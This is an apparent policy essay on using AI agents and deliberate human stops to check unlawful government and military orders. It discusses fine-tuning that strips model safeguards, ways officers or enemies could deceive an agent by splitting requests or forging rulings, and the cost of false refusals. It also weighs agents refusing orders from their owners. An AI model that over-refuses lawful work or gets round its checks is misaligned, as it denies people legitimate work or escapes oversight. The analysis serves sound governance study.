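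Developers usually build a software check by training the model on examples of orders it should and shouldn't carry out, and adding fixed rules for the clearest cases. A supply agent could, for example, decline to schedule a flight that has no stated purpose. It might also have access to more records than any clerk. A clerk who handles a request for trucks doesn't know about the unit's warehouse contract or its order for handcuffs, but an agent with all of these records could detect that somebody is setting up a jail.

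However, a model's owner can retrain it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used model, by training it further on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Developers have since worked on the problem, but a government that holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can always keep training the model or replace it. An outside inspector could make secret retraining harder by keeping a digital fingerprint of the approved version and comparing it with the fingerprint of the version in use, though detecting a change would not reverse it.

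An AI agent trained to follow the law can fail as a check without being retrained if the law itself is in dispute. White House lawyers defended the 2019 freeze on military aid to Ukraine, which the Government Accountability Office found illegal only months later. An agent in Mark Sandy's position would have needed an instruction about whose interpretation to follow. If it followed the president's lawyers, it would not have released the aid. If it followed its own reading of the statute, its developers would in effect have decided a constitutional question when they trained it. Designers can avoid much of this problem by having the agent refuse only plainly criminal orders and send doubtful ones to a named lawyer. But most orders in a slow takeover would be doubtful, so the agent would refer them to the lawyer rather than refuse them.

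False refusals would be the daily problem. Suppose a supply system handles 10,000 orders a day, one of which is unlawful. An agent that recognises 90% of unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones would refuse about 100 lawful orders every day. Commanders would demand a way to override it, and staff who used the override 100 times a day would soon use it on the unlawful order too. If the agent wrongly refused only one lawful order in 10,000, it would produce about two refusals a day, one of them usually justified, and a lawyer could study both. For this kind of work, a low rate of false refusals matters more than catching every bad order. (The rates are illustrations.)

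Some false refusals could kill people, for example if the agent held up a medical flight. Designers could let emergency orders through and review them afterwards. But the crews flying to the National Assembly in Seoul also said they were on an emergency mission, so such an exception might have let them through.

Both users and enemies can deceive the agent. An officer who knows what it checks for can split an illegal operation into requests that each look harmless, or enter a false purpose. An enemy could stop the supply system by forging a court ruling that makes a lawful order look illegal. In a letter to the Pentagon about NSPM-11, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate systems the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry to cause incidents, because an accident could lead another country to restrict American use of its bases or airspace. Human clerks fall for forgeries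 too, but a forgery that deceives one clerk may not deceive the next, while copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake everywhere.

That uniformity would help when the refusal is right. At Mare Island the Navy could threaten sailors one at a time, but if one copy of a model refuses a commander's order, every copy will. The commander would have to switch to another supplier's model, and the Pentagon now has several. Software refusal seems useful against a junior officer, a careless order or a plotter who doesn't control the system, but it offers little protection against the government that owns the system.

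### Stops that designers add on purpose

Designers can also put human stops back into an automated process, and choose where they will do the most good. Every stop has a price in speed:

| Design | Cost in speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory hold of two hours | Each action starts two hours later | Nobody uses the time to look |
| Two-person approval | Twice as much reviewing time | The second person trusts the first |
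| Independent data source | About half an hour per site | Both sources come from the same old file |
| Protected dissent channel | Little, unless a dissenter can stop work | The message arrives too late |
| Minimum staff or time per case | Caps the number of cases a day | Waivers become routine |

A hold delays each action without reducing how many a force can carry out. If planners put 1,000 fixed targets through a two-hour hold, the first strike happens two hours later, and the rest follow at the normal rate. But a missile launcher that will drive away in 20 minutes would be gone before the hold ended. Holds therefore suit strikes on buildings, large call-ups of reservists and changes to software, but not air defence or medical evacuation. A hold helps only if somebody uses the time, as the Tsar did when he reconsidered his mobilisation order in July 1914.

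Two-person approval works well only if the second person doesn't see the first one's answer. Suppose each reviewer working alone would catch 40% of bad cases. Two reviewers judging independently would catch 64%. If the second sees the first signature and relaxes, catching only 10% of what the first missed, the pair would catch 46%. Either way, the second approval doubles the staff needed. At ten minutes per review, 1,000 cases a day take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts with one approval, and 42 with two.

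A separate data source would probably have done more than a second signature to save the school in Minab, where several people had reviewed the same record. Checking a site against a second source might take half an hour, though that is a rough guess, and analysts can do most of this work before a war starts. The second source has to be independent of the first, as a new satellite photograph would be. A database that copies its labels from the first would repeat old mistakes and make them look better confirmed. Software can compare the sources for thousands of sites and send people only the sites where the sources disagree, which reduces the time people spend on checks.

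A dissent channel lets staff object without going through the commander they disagree with. The US State Department has had one since 1971 and forbids retaliation against people who use it. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to urge air strikes on the Syrian government, which shows that dissenters sometimes want more force. American policy did not change. American law also protects service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but inspectors general can lose their jobs, as several did in 2025.

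These channels take almost no time because they don't stop anything. A stronger version would let any analyst mark a target as doubtful and hold it until a named person replied. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 could have used such a mark. If analysts marked 1% of 1,000 targets a day and each mark took half an hour to resolve, this would add five hours of work a day. Some people would abuse the power or use it out of excessive caution, so the force would need to track who marked what and how often they were right.

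Minimum staffing rules are easy to verify, but an office can easily meet a quota of ten reviewers by giving the title to people who do other work. A minimum time per case comes closer to ensuring that each case is properly reviewed. If 20 reviewers work eight hours a day and spend at least ten minutes on each file, they can approve no more than 960 files a day, however many the software prepares. Their commander has to choose the most important ones, as commanders did when target files took longer to write. Reviewers might not read for the full ten minutes, but planting errors in some files would show whether they were reading.

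In a war that is going badly, a commander will ask to suspend all of these stops, and sometimes the request will be sound. The waiver rule in Directive 3000.09 is a reasonable model. In an emergency, the force could suspend a stop immediately if a named officer gave reasons, legislators received notice and the suspension expired after a few days. Without an expiry date, the suspension is likely to become normal, since nobody has to do anything to keep it in place.
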